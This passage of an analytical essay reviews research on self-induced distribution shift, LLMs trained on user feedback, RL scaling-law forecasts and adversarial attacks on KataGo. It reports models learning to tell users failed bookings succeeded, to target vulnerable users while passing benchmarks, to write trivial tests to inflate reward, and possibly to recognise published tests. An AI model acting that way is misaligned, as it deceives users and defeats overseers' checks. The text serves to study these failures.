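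Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they built the opportunity for self-induced shift into their environments, but reply that their claim concerns how much the training method increases the shift. This is a good but incomplete defense of the experiments. In the unit tests, the sacrifice is small and the benefit arrives one round later, and the agent in the prisoner's dilemma has only one parameter. The recommender results also depend on starting with a roughly even mix of users whose loyalty changes faster than their interests. The experiments show that an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive, but not how often it will do so in a large system with many other ways to improve its score.

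### Do self-supervised learners have the incentive?

Language models begin their training with self-supervised learning, mostly by predicting the next piece of existing text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that this training is "consequence-blind" when the text comes from humans, because the model's predictions cannot change text that people have already written.

Such a model can still prepare for later predictions, because training improves accuracy over a whole passage and some of the computation at one word may help with later words. But this differs from choosing a word to make the rest of the passage easier to predict. In an example from a comment on the post, a model predicts two items in order, and the second is always easy to predict when the first is 0. During training, the model receives the true first item before it predicts the second, so predicting 0 too often would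 increase the error on the first item without making the second any easier.

*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* agrees that guessing a fixed answer gives no training incentive to manipulate the world, and adds that the update method matters. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in a neural network, follows only the intended calculation from parameters to output. If a model accidentally found a way to alter the answer, trial and error would preserve and improve the trick, whereas backpropagation would be as likely to drop it as to keep it. Population-based training counts as trial and error here.

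Feedback can distort predictions even when a model has no incentive to change its data. Suppose people secretly watch a model's stock price forecasts and buy whenever it forecasts a rise, but do nothing when it forecasts a fall. Their purchases help the predicted rises come true, so the model's errors come mainly from predicted falls, and over time it stops predicting falls. The post suggests giving the model data on the purchases so that it can learn their effect on prices.

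*How LLMs are and are not myopic* acknowledges that the case for consequence-blindness weakens when models train on text that they or similar models influenced. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) assumes short-sighted prediction and leaves open how likely training is to produce it. Even a suitable training objective does not guarantee a short-sighted model.

Krueger's *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes fine-tuning a language model on the prisoner's dilemma, rewarding only the current round, and checking whether it cooperates with its future self. Krueger would treat cooperation as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. That seems too strong to me as a general rule, because the model might be imitating cooperative people in its training text. A model that defects is not clearly safe either, because it might recognise a published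 test.

### Language models trained on user feedback

The argument about fixed text no longer applies once developers train a model on reactions to its own answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, the model learned to tell users that failed flight bookings had succeeded. In another setting, it learned to leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, because users who tried it and enjoyed it later gave better ratings.

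These experiments go beyond the unit tests because the model had to find the harmful strategies in ordinary language, starting from mostly good behaviour. Only some of them involve self-induced shift. In the simulated therapy conversations, the model gave a single reply and received a rating, so it could exploit a user's existing weakness but not change any later input. The booking and advice conversations had two turns, so the first reply could affect what came next. Conversations of up to ten turns did not produce much more harm, but Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so the effect of a longer horizon remains unclear.

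The therapy results still matter for forecasts because they show that tests can miss harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from context and treated the others appropriately. A random sample of 300 conversations would include about six with such users, but a benchmark might include none. The model's scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no different from before training.

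Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the trained model stopped lying about success and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

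The study's main weakness is that language models played the users, and their prompts made some of them easy to exploit. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting is unrealistic. However, *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that OpenAI attributed a sycophantic model update partly to a new reward based on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A model can also influence its score by helping to write its own tests. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write test cases for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests.

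Their alternative method, also called MONA, rewards each step separately, so the model cannot earn a higher reward later by writing easier tests. An overseer accounts for later effects by judging in advance whether a step will be useful. The model trained this way had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The method does not prevent sycophancy within a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the original problem can return if the overseer's approval depends on how the step turned out, because the model can then earn more reward by influencing later results.

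Self-induced shift in the training data can amplify a behaviour that nobody deliberately rewards. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model so that its better answers tended to mention "AI". A judge then ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one did not; the reverse was true in 0.12%. Further training on these preferences raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%.

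When two answers had similar content, the judge preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it did not favour the word itself. The amplification also disappeared when Hahm and colleagues removed the link between the word and answer quality. Because they planted that link, the experiment does not show how often such links arise naturally. It does show that a behaviour's rate before preference training can be a poor forecast of its rate afterwards, even if the judges have no preference for the behaviour.

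*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes tracking how users change over long periods, including whether they lose skills, and using the results as constraints or rewards in training. This could expose harms that a rating after one conversation would miss. But rewarding a model for long-term changes in its users lengthens its horizon, and if the measurements were flawed, training would reward it for changing users in the wrong way. Using the measurements only to choose between finished models would not fully avoid this, because repeated selection is itself an outer loop.

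## Training experiments: extrapolating the performance of reinforcement-learning agents

A learner's skill at a fixed task may improve predictably even if feedback between the learner and its data makes its behaviour hard to foresee. Developers rely on this kind of regularity when they pretrain language models on text. They use a scaling law, a formula that relates performance to compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training). They fit the formula to small training runs and extrapolate it to a large one.

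A reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards for its own actions, so each improvement changes the data it learns from next, whereas a language model trained on a fixed set of text sees the same data however much it improves. Small training runs can give misleading forecasts even without this feedback. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes how small runs led major studies of language models to conflicting scaling laws, and cites a survey that found laws built from small models unreliable.

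### Elo ratings and self-play

Since an agent's win rate against equal copies of itself stays near half, researchers make many different versions play each other and give each one an Elo rating, as in chess. If two players have ratings r_i and r_j, the expected score of player i, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Under the Elo formula, a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating leaves the expected scores unchanged. The formula assumes that a single number captures each player's strength. That assumption fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, and a rating from one pool of players may not hold against new opponents.

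Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds c Elo points. An agent with k times its opponent's compute then has k^(c/400) to 1 odds of winning. A straight line on a chart of Elo against the logarithm of compute therefore means that the odds of winning follow a power law in the ratio of compute.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) found such a line for Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, DeepMind's algorithm combining a neural network with a tree search and learning entirely from self-play. Between random and perfect play, the best rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Jones's rule of thumb was that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games.

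The same two thirds follows from a toy model in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A slope of 500 implies a little more, about 70%. Neumann and Gros (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that exactly two thirds would require a slope of 400.

Jones also extrapolated from easy problems to hard ones, using Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Laws fitted to the smaller boards gave good predictions for the larger ones. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The highest possible rating was known because a conventional program can play Hex perfectly on boards of this size, whereas the best possible performance on most tasks is unknown.

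Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players line up tokens on a board with rotating quadrants. In both games the slope was about 220 points per tenfold increase in compute, so doubling the compute gives an expected score of only 59%. They don't know why the Hex slope is more than twice as steep, but suggest that the game or the network design could explain it. A forecast for Connect Four based on the Hex slope would have predicted more than double the actual gain.

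A network's error on positions labelled by a game solver poorly predicted how its strength at playing the same game would scale.

### Forecasts for Starpilot and Craftax

These studies mostly fitted curves to existing results. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) tested its forecasts on training runs with up to a hundred times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The agents were trained on two games that generate new levels automatically. In Starpilot, the agent flies a spaceship and shoots enemies. In Craftax, it gathers resources, fights, and descends through a series of levels.

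The agents play alone and learn by an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates the reward that will follow. The experiment had four steps:

1. **Training settings.** At budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations, Zheng and colleagues tried 49 combinations of learning rate and batch size on each of several model sizes. They fitted power laws to the combinations that did best.
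2. **Model size.** On a fixed budget, a larger model sees fewer frames of the game. At five budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, they trained models of different sizes, with ten random seeds for each, and estimated the best size.
3. **Performance.** They fitted a straight line to the best Elo rating at these five budgets against the logarithm of compute.
4. **Test.** They trained a range of sizes at 10¹⁸ operations, then only the size that their law recommended at 10¹⁹.

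The agents have no opponents, so their ratings come from simulated contests. Every agent plays the same 1,024 reserved levels. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level wins that level, and a tie counts as half a win for each. A policy that acts at random has a rating of 0.

The fitted law for Craftax, with C for the number of operations, is

Elo = 223.86 log₁₀(C) − 1987

At C = 10¹⁹, this gives a rating of about 2267, but the agents achieved 2186. An agent rated 81 points higher than another should win about 61% of levels, compared with 50% for equal agents, so the forecast was off by about 11 percentage points in win rate.

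| Game | Operations | Forecast Elo | Achieved Elo | Error in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10¹⁸ | 1151.5 | 1110.7 | +5.8 |
| Starpilot | 10¹⁹ | 1392.5 | 1312.3 | +11.3 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2043.0 | 2087.5 | −6.4 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2266.8 | 2185.9 | +11.4 |

The laws predicted performance well for such a long extrapolation. The Craftax law forecast a gain of 448 points between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. The agents finished 367 points above the law's value at 10¹⁷, which is 82% of the forecast gain. In Starpilot, the agents achieved 83% of the forecast gain.

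In Craftax, the rating of agents of the recommended size at both budgets rose by only 123 points over the last tenfold increase, from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹, against a forecast of 224. The shortfall could be chance or the beginning of a plateau, and a forecast for 10²⁰ would depend on which it is. Four test results in two games are also too few to estimate how often such forecasts come within, say, 100 points of the actual rating.

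The laws for model size and training settings were accurate enough to be useful. At 10¹⁸ operations, the recommended model size was 31% too large in Starpilot and 3% too large in Craftax. Using it instead of the best size lowered performance by 8 Elo points in Starpilot and 25 in Craftax.

### Predictable ratings, unpredictable scores

Zheng and colleagues also tried to forecast the mean return, the average total reward per game. In Starpilot, a straight line fitted the smaller runs well but extrapolated much worse than the Elo line did. In Craftax, a straight line didn't fit the smaller runs, and its error at 10¹⁸ operations was very large.

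They attribute this to how designers set rewards. The size of a reward need not reflect how much an agent had to learn to earn it, so the average reward can jump when the agent reaches a part of the game that offers more. Elo ratings avoid the problem because they depend only on which agent did better on each level, not on the margin.

However, because Elo ignores the margin, it can improve while the average and the worst cases both get worse. Suppose a new agent scores one point more than the old one on 90% of levels and 100 points less on the other 10%. Its Elo rating is 382 points higher, but its average score is 9.1 points lower. Anyone worried about rare, severe failures needs to forecast the average or the worst cases.

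A rating also can't be converted into a result on the task, so a forecast rating of 2267 doesn't imply any particular percentage on the Craftax benchmark. At 10¹⁹ operations, the agents scored 54.0%. The previous best published result was 20.6%, but these agents trained on 135 billion frames instead of 4 billion. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo-based laws may be less informative where the rewards themselves matter.

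Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) got a smoother curve in a different way, by measuring an agent's performance as the smallest amount of compute that could train an equally good agent. Their measure helps to choose a model size, but it can't forecast performance from compute because it defines performance as compute. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted a different formula to Hilton and colleagues' Starpilot data and extrapolated it accurately. This result is encouraging, but Starpilot was also the easier of the two games for Zheng and colleagues.

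### When one skill replaces another

A smooth overall trend can hide changes in the agents' behavior. A larger Craftax model did better than a smaller one with 10¹⁴ operations, worse with 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again with 10¹⁵. A developer who saw only the first two results might have concluded that larger models fall behind as training continues.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the reversal to the game's rule for moving between levels. On most levels, the agent has to defeat at least eight enemies to open the door to the next level. On the first level, the door to the dungeon below is always open, but it is inside a mountain and hard to reach. Agents therefore learn to fight before they learn to enter the dungeon. Once they learn to enter it, which is more rewarding, they stop fighting on the way, even though fighting still earns rewards.

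An agent that replaces fighting with another skill doesn't need a larger network, because it can reuse the capacity that fighting took up. The smaller model then has the advantage, since it trains on more of the game for the same compute. Records of what the agents achieved support this account. Up to 10¹⁴ operations, agents of every size rarely entered the dungeon. At 3 × 10¹⁴, they had learned to enter it and were avoiding battles.

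The pattern resembles ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. It is a form of self-induced shift because an agent that heads straight for the dungeon gets less practice at fighting. Zheng and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture and note that other learning algorithms might behave differently.

The reversal also affects how much confidence the Craftax law deserves. Zheng and colleagues left the 10¹⁴ results out of their fits for the training settings because they had seen the reversal, and the Elo law starts at 10¹⁵, just after it. This is a reasonable way to find the later trend, but a forecaster with only small runs doesn't know which of them to leave out. Another exchange of skills could occur beyond 10¹⁹. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law applies to every reinforcement-learning environment.

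Self-play has a similar problem. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero agents on Checkers and on Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds. Ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point, then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents with different training settings achieved higher ratings.

In both games, players remove pieces until few are left, so many games end in the same few positions. These endings are among the most common positions in the training data, although they matter little because a simple search can find the right move. In Oware, larger networks predicted the results of late positions better than smaller networks did, but were worse on openings. The largest network's error on early positions fell at first, then rose towards the end of training.

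Neumann and Gros suggest that the network forgets openings because the estimated value of an opening keeps changing as the agent's play changes, while the value of a nearly finished game stays fixed. They haven't confirmed this mechanism, and removing all late-game positions from the training data doesn't solve the problem. But the reversal is clear, and an extrapolation from the smaller networks would have had the wrong sign.

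### A ceiling for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models after pretraining. The model writes solutions to problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes correct solutions more likely. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, a forecast that extends its rise in a straight line will eventually be wrong.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off:

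R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the accuracy before this training and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply accuracy rises. With B = 1.7, the model makes 76% of the gain by 2C_mid and 98% by 10C_mid.

In their largest test, they trained a model with eight billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, setting aside 1,000 of them for evaluation. They fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), then continued the run to 100,000. The new results closely followed the curve. The curve's ceiling was 64.5% accuracy, and the model levelled off near 65%.

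The estimated ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law of the kind used for pretraining, fitted to the same results as the sigmoid, gave a ceiling of 100%. When Khatri and colleagues left out the results from before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, while the sigmoid's stayed at 64.5%.

They also trained three shorter runs with the same method. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 1.5 percentage points, so they suggest an error margin of two points. That margin covers chance differences between runs, but not the error from choosing the wrong formula.

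The accurate forecasts come from methods that Khatri and colleagues selected partly because they were stable. Their initial method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers were cut off for being too long. With other methods, performance rose quickly but levelled off early. Training on small batches of problems, for example, gave better performance at first but a lower ceiling than training on large ones. The results show that some methods are predictable once a developer has found them, not that reinforcement learning is predictable in general.

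### Why early results don't reveal the ceiling

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, object that a short run can't reliably identify the sigmoid's ceiling. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the curve is approximately

R₀ + (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B

Doubling both the possible gain A − R₀ and C_mid^B leaves this expression unchanged. Early results therefore can't distinguish a low ceiling that the model approaches soon from a high one that it approaches later. For instance, the expression is the same for two curves that start at 20% with B = 1 if one has a ceiling of 60% and C_mid = 10 and the other has a ceiling of 100% and C_mid = 20.

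| Compute | Accuracy with a 60% ceiling | Accuracy with a 100% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| 100 | 56.4% | 86.7% |

Up to a compute of 2, the curves differ by less than one percentage point, which ordinary noise could easily hide. At a compute of 100, they differ by 30 points. Khatri and colleagues could estimate the ceiling because the first half of their longest run already included much of the bend. They also extrapolated by a factor of only two, compared with a factor of 100 in the Craftax test.

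Shen and colleagues studied chess-playing language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The models learned from human games, then from examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. Only the runs with 20-million-parameter models lasted long enough for a sigmoid fit, and their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%. Finding the ceilings of larger models would take roughly ten times more reinforcement-learning compute per run.

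For the rest, they used a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which approximates the sigmoid over a short range. They could predict the line from pretraining. Models with a lower error on human games were more accurate after reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games improved faster.

To test the predictions, the researchers left out each of 36 runs in turn, refitted the formulas to the others, and predicted the missing run. The typical error was about 1.9 percentage points when they used only the model's size and the amount of pretraining data, and 1.0 point when they also used its measured pretraining error. This test is mostly interpolation, since the other runs usually included models of the same size. When they instead left out every run of one size, the error was below 2 points for each of the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the largest, 680 million parameters.

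### Twice the compute in mathematics, coding and planning

The tests by Khatri and colleagues mostly used problems like those in training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, checked whether the same formulas work for other subjects. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted a sigmoid and a straight line to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point total compute had nearly doubled.

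Forecasts for the mathematics tests and for the average score across tests were reliable over this range. Forecasts for coding and planning varied more. Averages are easier to predict partly because fluctuations on individual tests cancel out.

The two formulas often fit the first 200 steps almost equally well. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, for example, the sigmoid explained 98.1% of the variation in the first model's scores and the line explained 98.2%. After step 200, the scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line. The scores of the model that also trained on coding began to level off, so the sigmoid predicted them better and the line increasingly overestimated them. A good fit to the early results therefore didn't show which formula would better predict the later ones.

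The estimated ceilings were even less certain. For the second model on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the sigmoid's ceiling was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. The model had already scored 36.7% at step 200. Depending on the unit, the same results suggest that it could improve by about 12 more points or only about 1.

### A fixed test with moving training data

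Forecasts like these can work despite self-induced shift because the evaluation tasks stay fixed. The Craftax agents changed what they saw in training, but not the 1,024 levels used to rate them. Khatri and colleagues let the model's progress change its curriculum by dropping a problem from training once the model had solved it in at least 90% of attempts. They kept the same 1,000 evaluation problems, so accuracy on those problems still measured progress.

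Repeated training runs provide another source of regularity. Ten runs that differ only in their random seeds are exchangeable with each other, even though the games within each run are not, since the agent learns as it plays. Each run also includes the whole feedback loop, so a developer can measure how much the result varies at a given budget. Extrapolating to a larger budget still requires assuming that the trend continues, which ten small runs can't guarantee.

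Developers of a deployed agent that learns from its users can keep a fixed set of test tasks, but the users' requests will continue to change. The developers also can't rerun last year with the same users and a different random seed, as they could with a training experiment.

Even a correct forecast covers only performance on the chosen tasks. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen on mathematics, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 14.3% to 33.1%, but its accuracy at using software tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, and its accuracy on WildJailbreak, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, from 29.4% to 21.0%. Training on the same mathematics problems raised the tool-use accuracy of another model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, from 43.3% to 52.6%.

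Even an accurate forecast of Qwen's performance in mathematics would not have predicted one of its failures with tools. When asked for facts about axolotls, the original model made a single correct request to a database. After training, the model made the same request, then invented further turns of the conversation and repeated the request, so its answer failed the test.

Training can also make rare behaviour common. On easy chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes strengthened correct moves to which the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Similarly, in a sample of 240 questions, 12.7% of the trained Qwen model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these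 strategies may have been too rare to show up in 16 attempts, but someone testing the original model this way could not have told them apart from new ones.

Developers could fit a separate curve to the rate of refusals or any other behaviour they care about. They would have to choose the test before the behaviour changed, and the behaviour would have to occur often enough in small runs for them to estimate a trend.

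## Stress tests of agents that choose their own opponents and tasks

The accurate forecasts for Craftax and for mathematics problems relied on a fixed test that training could not alter. Agents that learn by self-play often have no such test, because their developers mostly measure them against related agents. An agent that picks its own training levels has the same problem if developers judge it by its success on those levels. Researchers can check such measurements by choosing the opponents or levels themselves. They can train an opponent to look for the agent's weaknesses, or test the agent on levels drawn from the distribution it will meet in use.

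### Cycles and crowded rating pools

Under the Elo formula, odds multiply, so if A has odds of 2 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 3 to 1 against C, then A must have odds of 6 to 1 against C. Elo ratings therefore can't fit a non-transitive game, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, all three choices get the same rating, so Elo predicts a 50% chance that rock beats scissors, when it always does.

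Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, examined a cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo used a value network, which estimates who is winning. Another used a policy network, which suggests moves. The third program was Zen, a rival to AlphaGo. They fitted Elo ratings to the results of eight programs, including these three:

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction | Prediction of the extended formula |
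|---|---|---|---|
| Value-network AlphaGo against policy-network AlphaGo | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy-network AlphaGo against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value-network AlphaGo | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. A fitted rating matches a player's average result against the whole pool, and many different sets of results have the same averages. The policy-network version's perfect record against Zen raises its rating, and so raises its predicted chance of beating the value-network version, although it usually loses to that version.

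The extended formula gives each player two more numbers, c and d, and adds c_i d_j − d_i c_j to the difference in ratings. This term changes sign when the players swap places, and it can make A the favourite against B, B against C and C against A. The formula predicts all three winners correctly, but Balduzzi and colleagues fitted it to results that already included the cycle. It can't show in advance how players will do against an opponent that has never joined the pool.

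*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows that Elo can also misrank players when there is no cycle. Suppose player 1 beats both of the others 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 wins 55% of its games overall and player 2 wins 70%, so player 2 gets the higher rating even though it usually loses to player 1.

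Self-play adds a further distortion because the pool consists largely of successive versions of one agent. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each player, a fitted Elo formula predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the prediction falls to about 63%, although neither A nor C has changed. They recommend a voting method in which adding copies of a player does not change the ranking.

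The volunteer project that trains KataGo, an open-source Go program, rates its networks using more than two million games. It mixes many networks in these games to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but warns that the ratings may still be slightly inflated because KataGo networks play only each other. Mixing helps if the networks have different weaknesses, but their games may never expose a weakness they all share.

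### An opponent that looks for weaknesses

Researchers had good reasons to expect strong self-play agents to be hard to exploit. Idealised self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit in a two-player game like Go. Some also argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) tested this expectation by training an adversary against KataGo.

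KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search possible continuations, in a number of steps called "visits". With 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. An ordinary self-play agent plans ahead by assuming its opponent plays as it does, but the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run this network on any position, but the attack didn't use its weights. The adversary began with random play and would have lost almost every game to a strong opponent, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo, moved on to later ones, and then increased KataGo's search.

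The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing while behind on points, then passed too, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this defended version.

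Repeating the attack on the defended program produced a "cyclic" adversary with a different strategy. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. The adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the defended program when that program played without search. It also won 973 of 1,000 games against the original program when that program used 4,096 search steps per move. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

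The adversary's win rate fell only gradually as KataGo searched more. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched a million steps per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The attack's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes positions from games KataGo lost where it still missed the right move after a billion steps.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professional Go players, but it loses to human amateurs. Ratings based on games against people would put the adversary below the amateurs and predict that it has almost no chance against KataGo.

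KataGo's forecasts of its own results also failed in the games it lost to the adversary. It typically predicted a win with more than 99% probability until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. In self-play games, the kind it had learned from, the same network's forecasts were much more accurate for most of the game.

People can use the weakness too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

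### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, a network trained this way beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Its loss rate is between about 5% and 7%, using the same interval as for the 300 jobs earlier.

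Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the patched networks. The new version won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo now searched 4,096 steps per move. The 5–7% interval was still correct for the old adversary. But a real attacker would adapt to the defence, so a defender needs to know the loss rate against an adversary trained afterwards.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later networks and tried two further defences. A network from December 2023 had received more than twice as much of this special training as the May network. *Beyond the Board* reports that it still lost 65% of its games to a new cyclic adversary when searching for 4,096 steps, and 27% at 65,536 steps. Another adversary found a "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and the rule against repeating positions then prevents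 it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo searched for 512 steps, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic adversary, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 steps.

The next defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the new KataGo. With at least 16 steps of search, each version of KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary won 42% of its games against the last KataGo when KataGo used 65,536 steps.

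A separate adversary was trained against the final KataGo, without using the versions in between and with less than 5% of KataGo's compute. It won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096. The arms race therefore protected KataGo against some attacks when it searched enough.

The remaining defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but a cyclic adversary still beat it in 78% of games.

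| Defended or redesigned program | New adversary's win rate | Program's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| More such training, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Positions from newer attacks added, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

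For forecasting how the next defence will fare, each row of this table counts as one trial, however many games it involved. In all six trials, a new adversary won more than 40% of its games against a program with at least 4,096 steps of search. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for the chance of such a result would run from 54% to 100%, but the researchers overlapped and many of the attacks built on earlier ones. Even so, six results of this kind are more informative about the next defence than 2,000 games against an old adversary.

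The compute needed for an attack may be easier to forecast than whether the attack will succeed. Tseng and colleagues found that defences generally increased the compute attackers needed. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training against attacks could make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of compute. However, the attacks in the arms race used 18 times as much compute as the defences, so generating enough attacks to train on would also take a lot of compute.

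### Why self-play results missed the weakness

In self-play, both players have the same weaknesses. If a Go program cannot evaluate a ring of stones, neither copy will deliberately set a trap that relies on one. When such a position arises by chance, one of the two copies still wins, so the win rate stays at one half whether or not the weakness exists.

Games against a variety of opponents are more informative, but a rare weakness may barely affect their average result. Suppose an agent loses from a position that arises in one of every 100,000 ordinary games. Fixing this weakness would raise its average win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, and a sample of 300 games would miss the position 99.7% of the time. But an opponent that can bring about the position at will would win every game. Reweighting, which worked for the shift from easy to hard jobs, cannot help if the position never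 appears in the sample.

Playing a network against ordinary opponents measures its average performance over a fixed distribution of games, while an adversary searches for the network's worst case. The adversary also adapts its play to the particular network it faces, so deploying a new network changes the distribution of games.

By elimination, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that only plays an opponent with its own strength and reasoning may explore less. They acknowledge that deep learning more generally could also be the cause. Wu's account in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* is compatible with both explanations. He says that a simple local rule for judging whether a group of stones will survive usually works but fails for groups that form a loop. Loops are rare in training games, so the network applies the same rule to them. Wu reports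 that, after training on hand-made examples, KataGo correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved because there are too many variations to cover.

In August 2026, the KataGo project began moving self-play to transformer networks, which it describes as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. Their higher ratings come from games among KataGo networks, so they are not evidence that the weakness is gone. The earlier experiment with a vision transformer suggests that changing the architecture is not enough to remove it, although that program was weaker and had no special training on cyclic positions. Only a new attack on the new networks would show whether the weakness remains.

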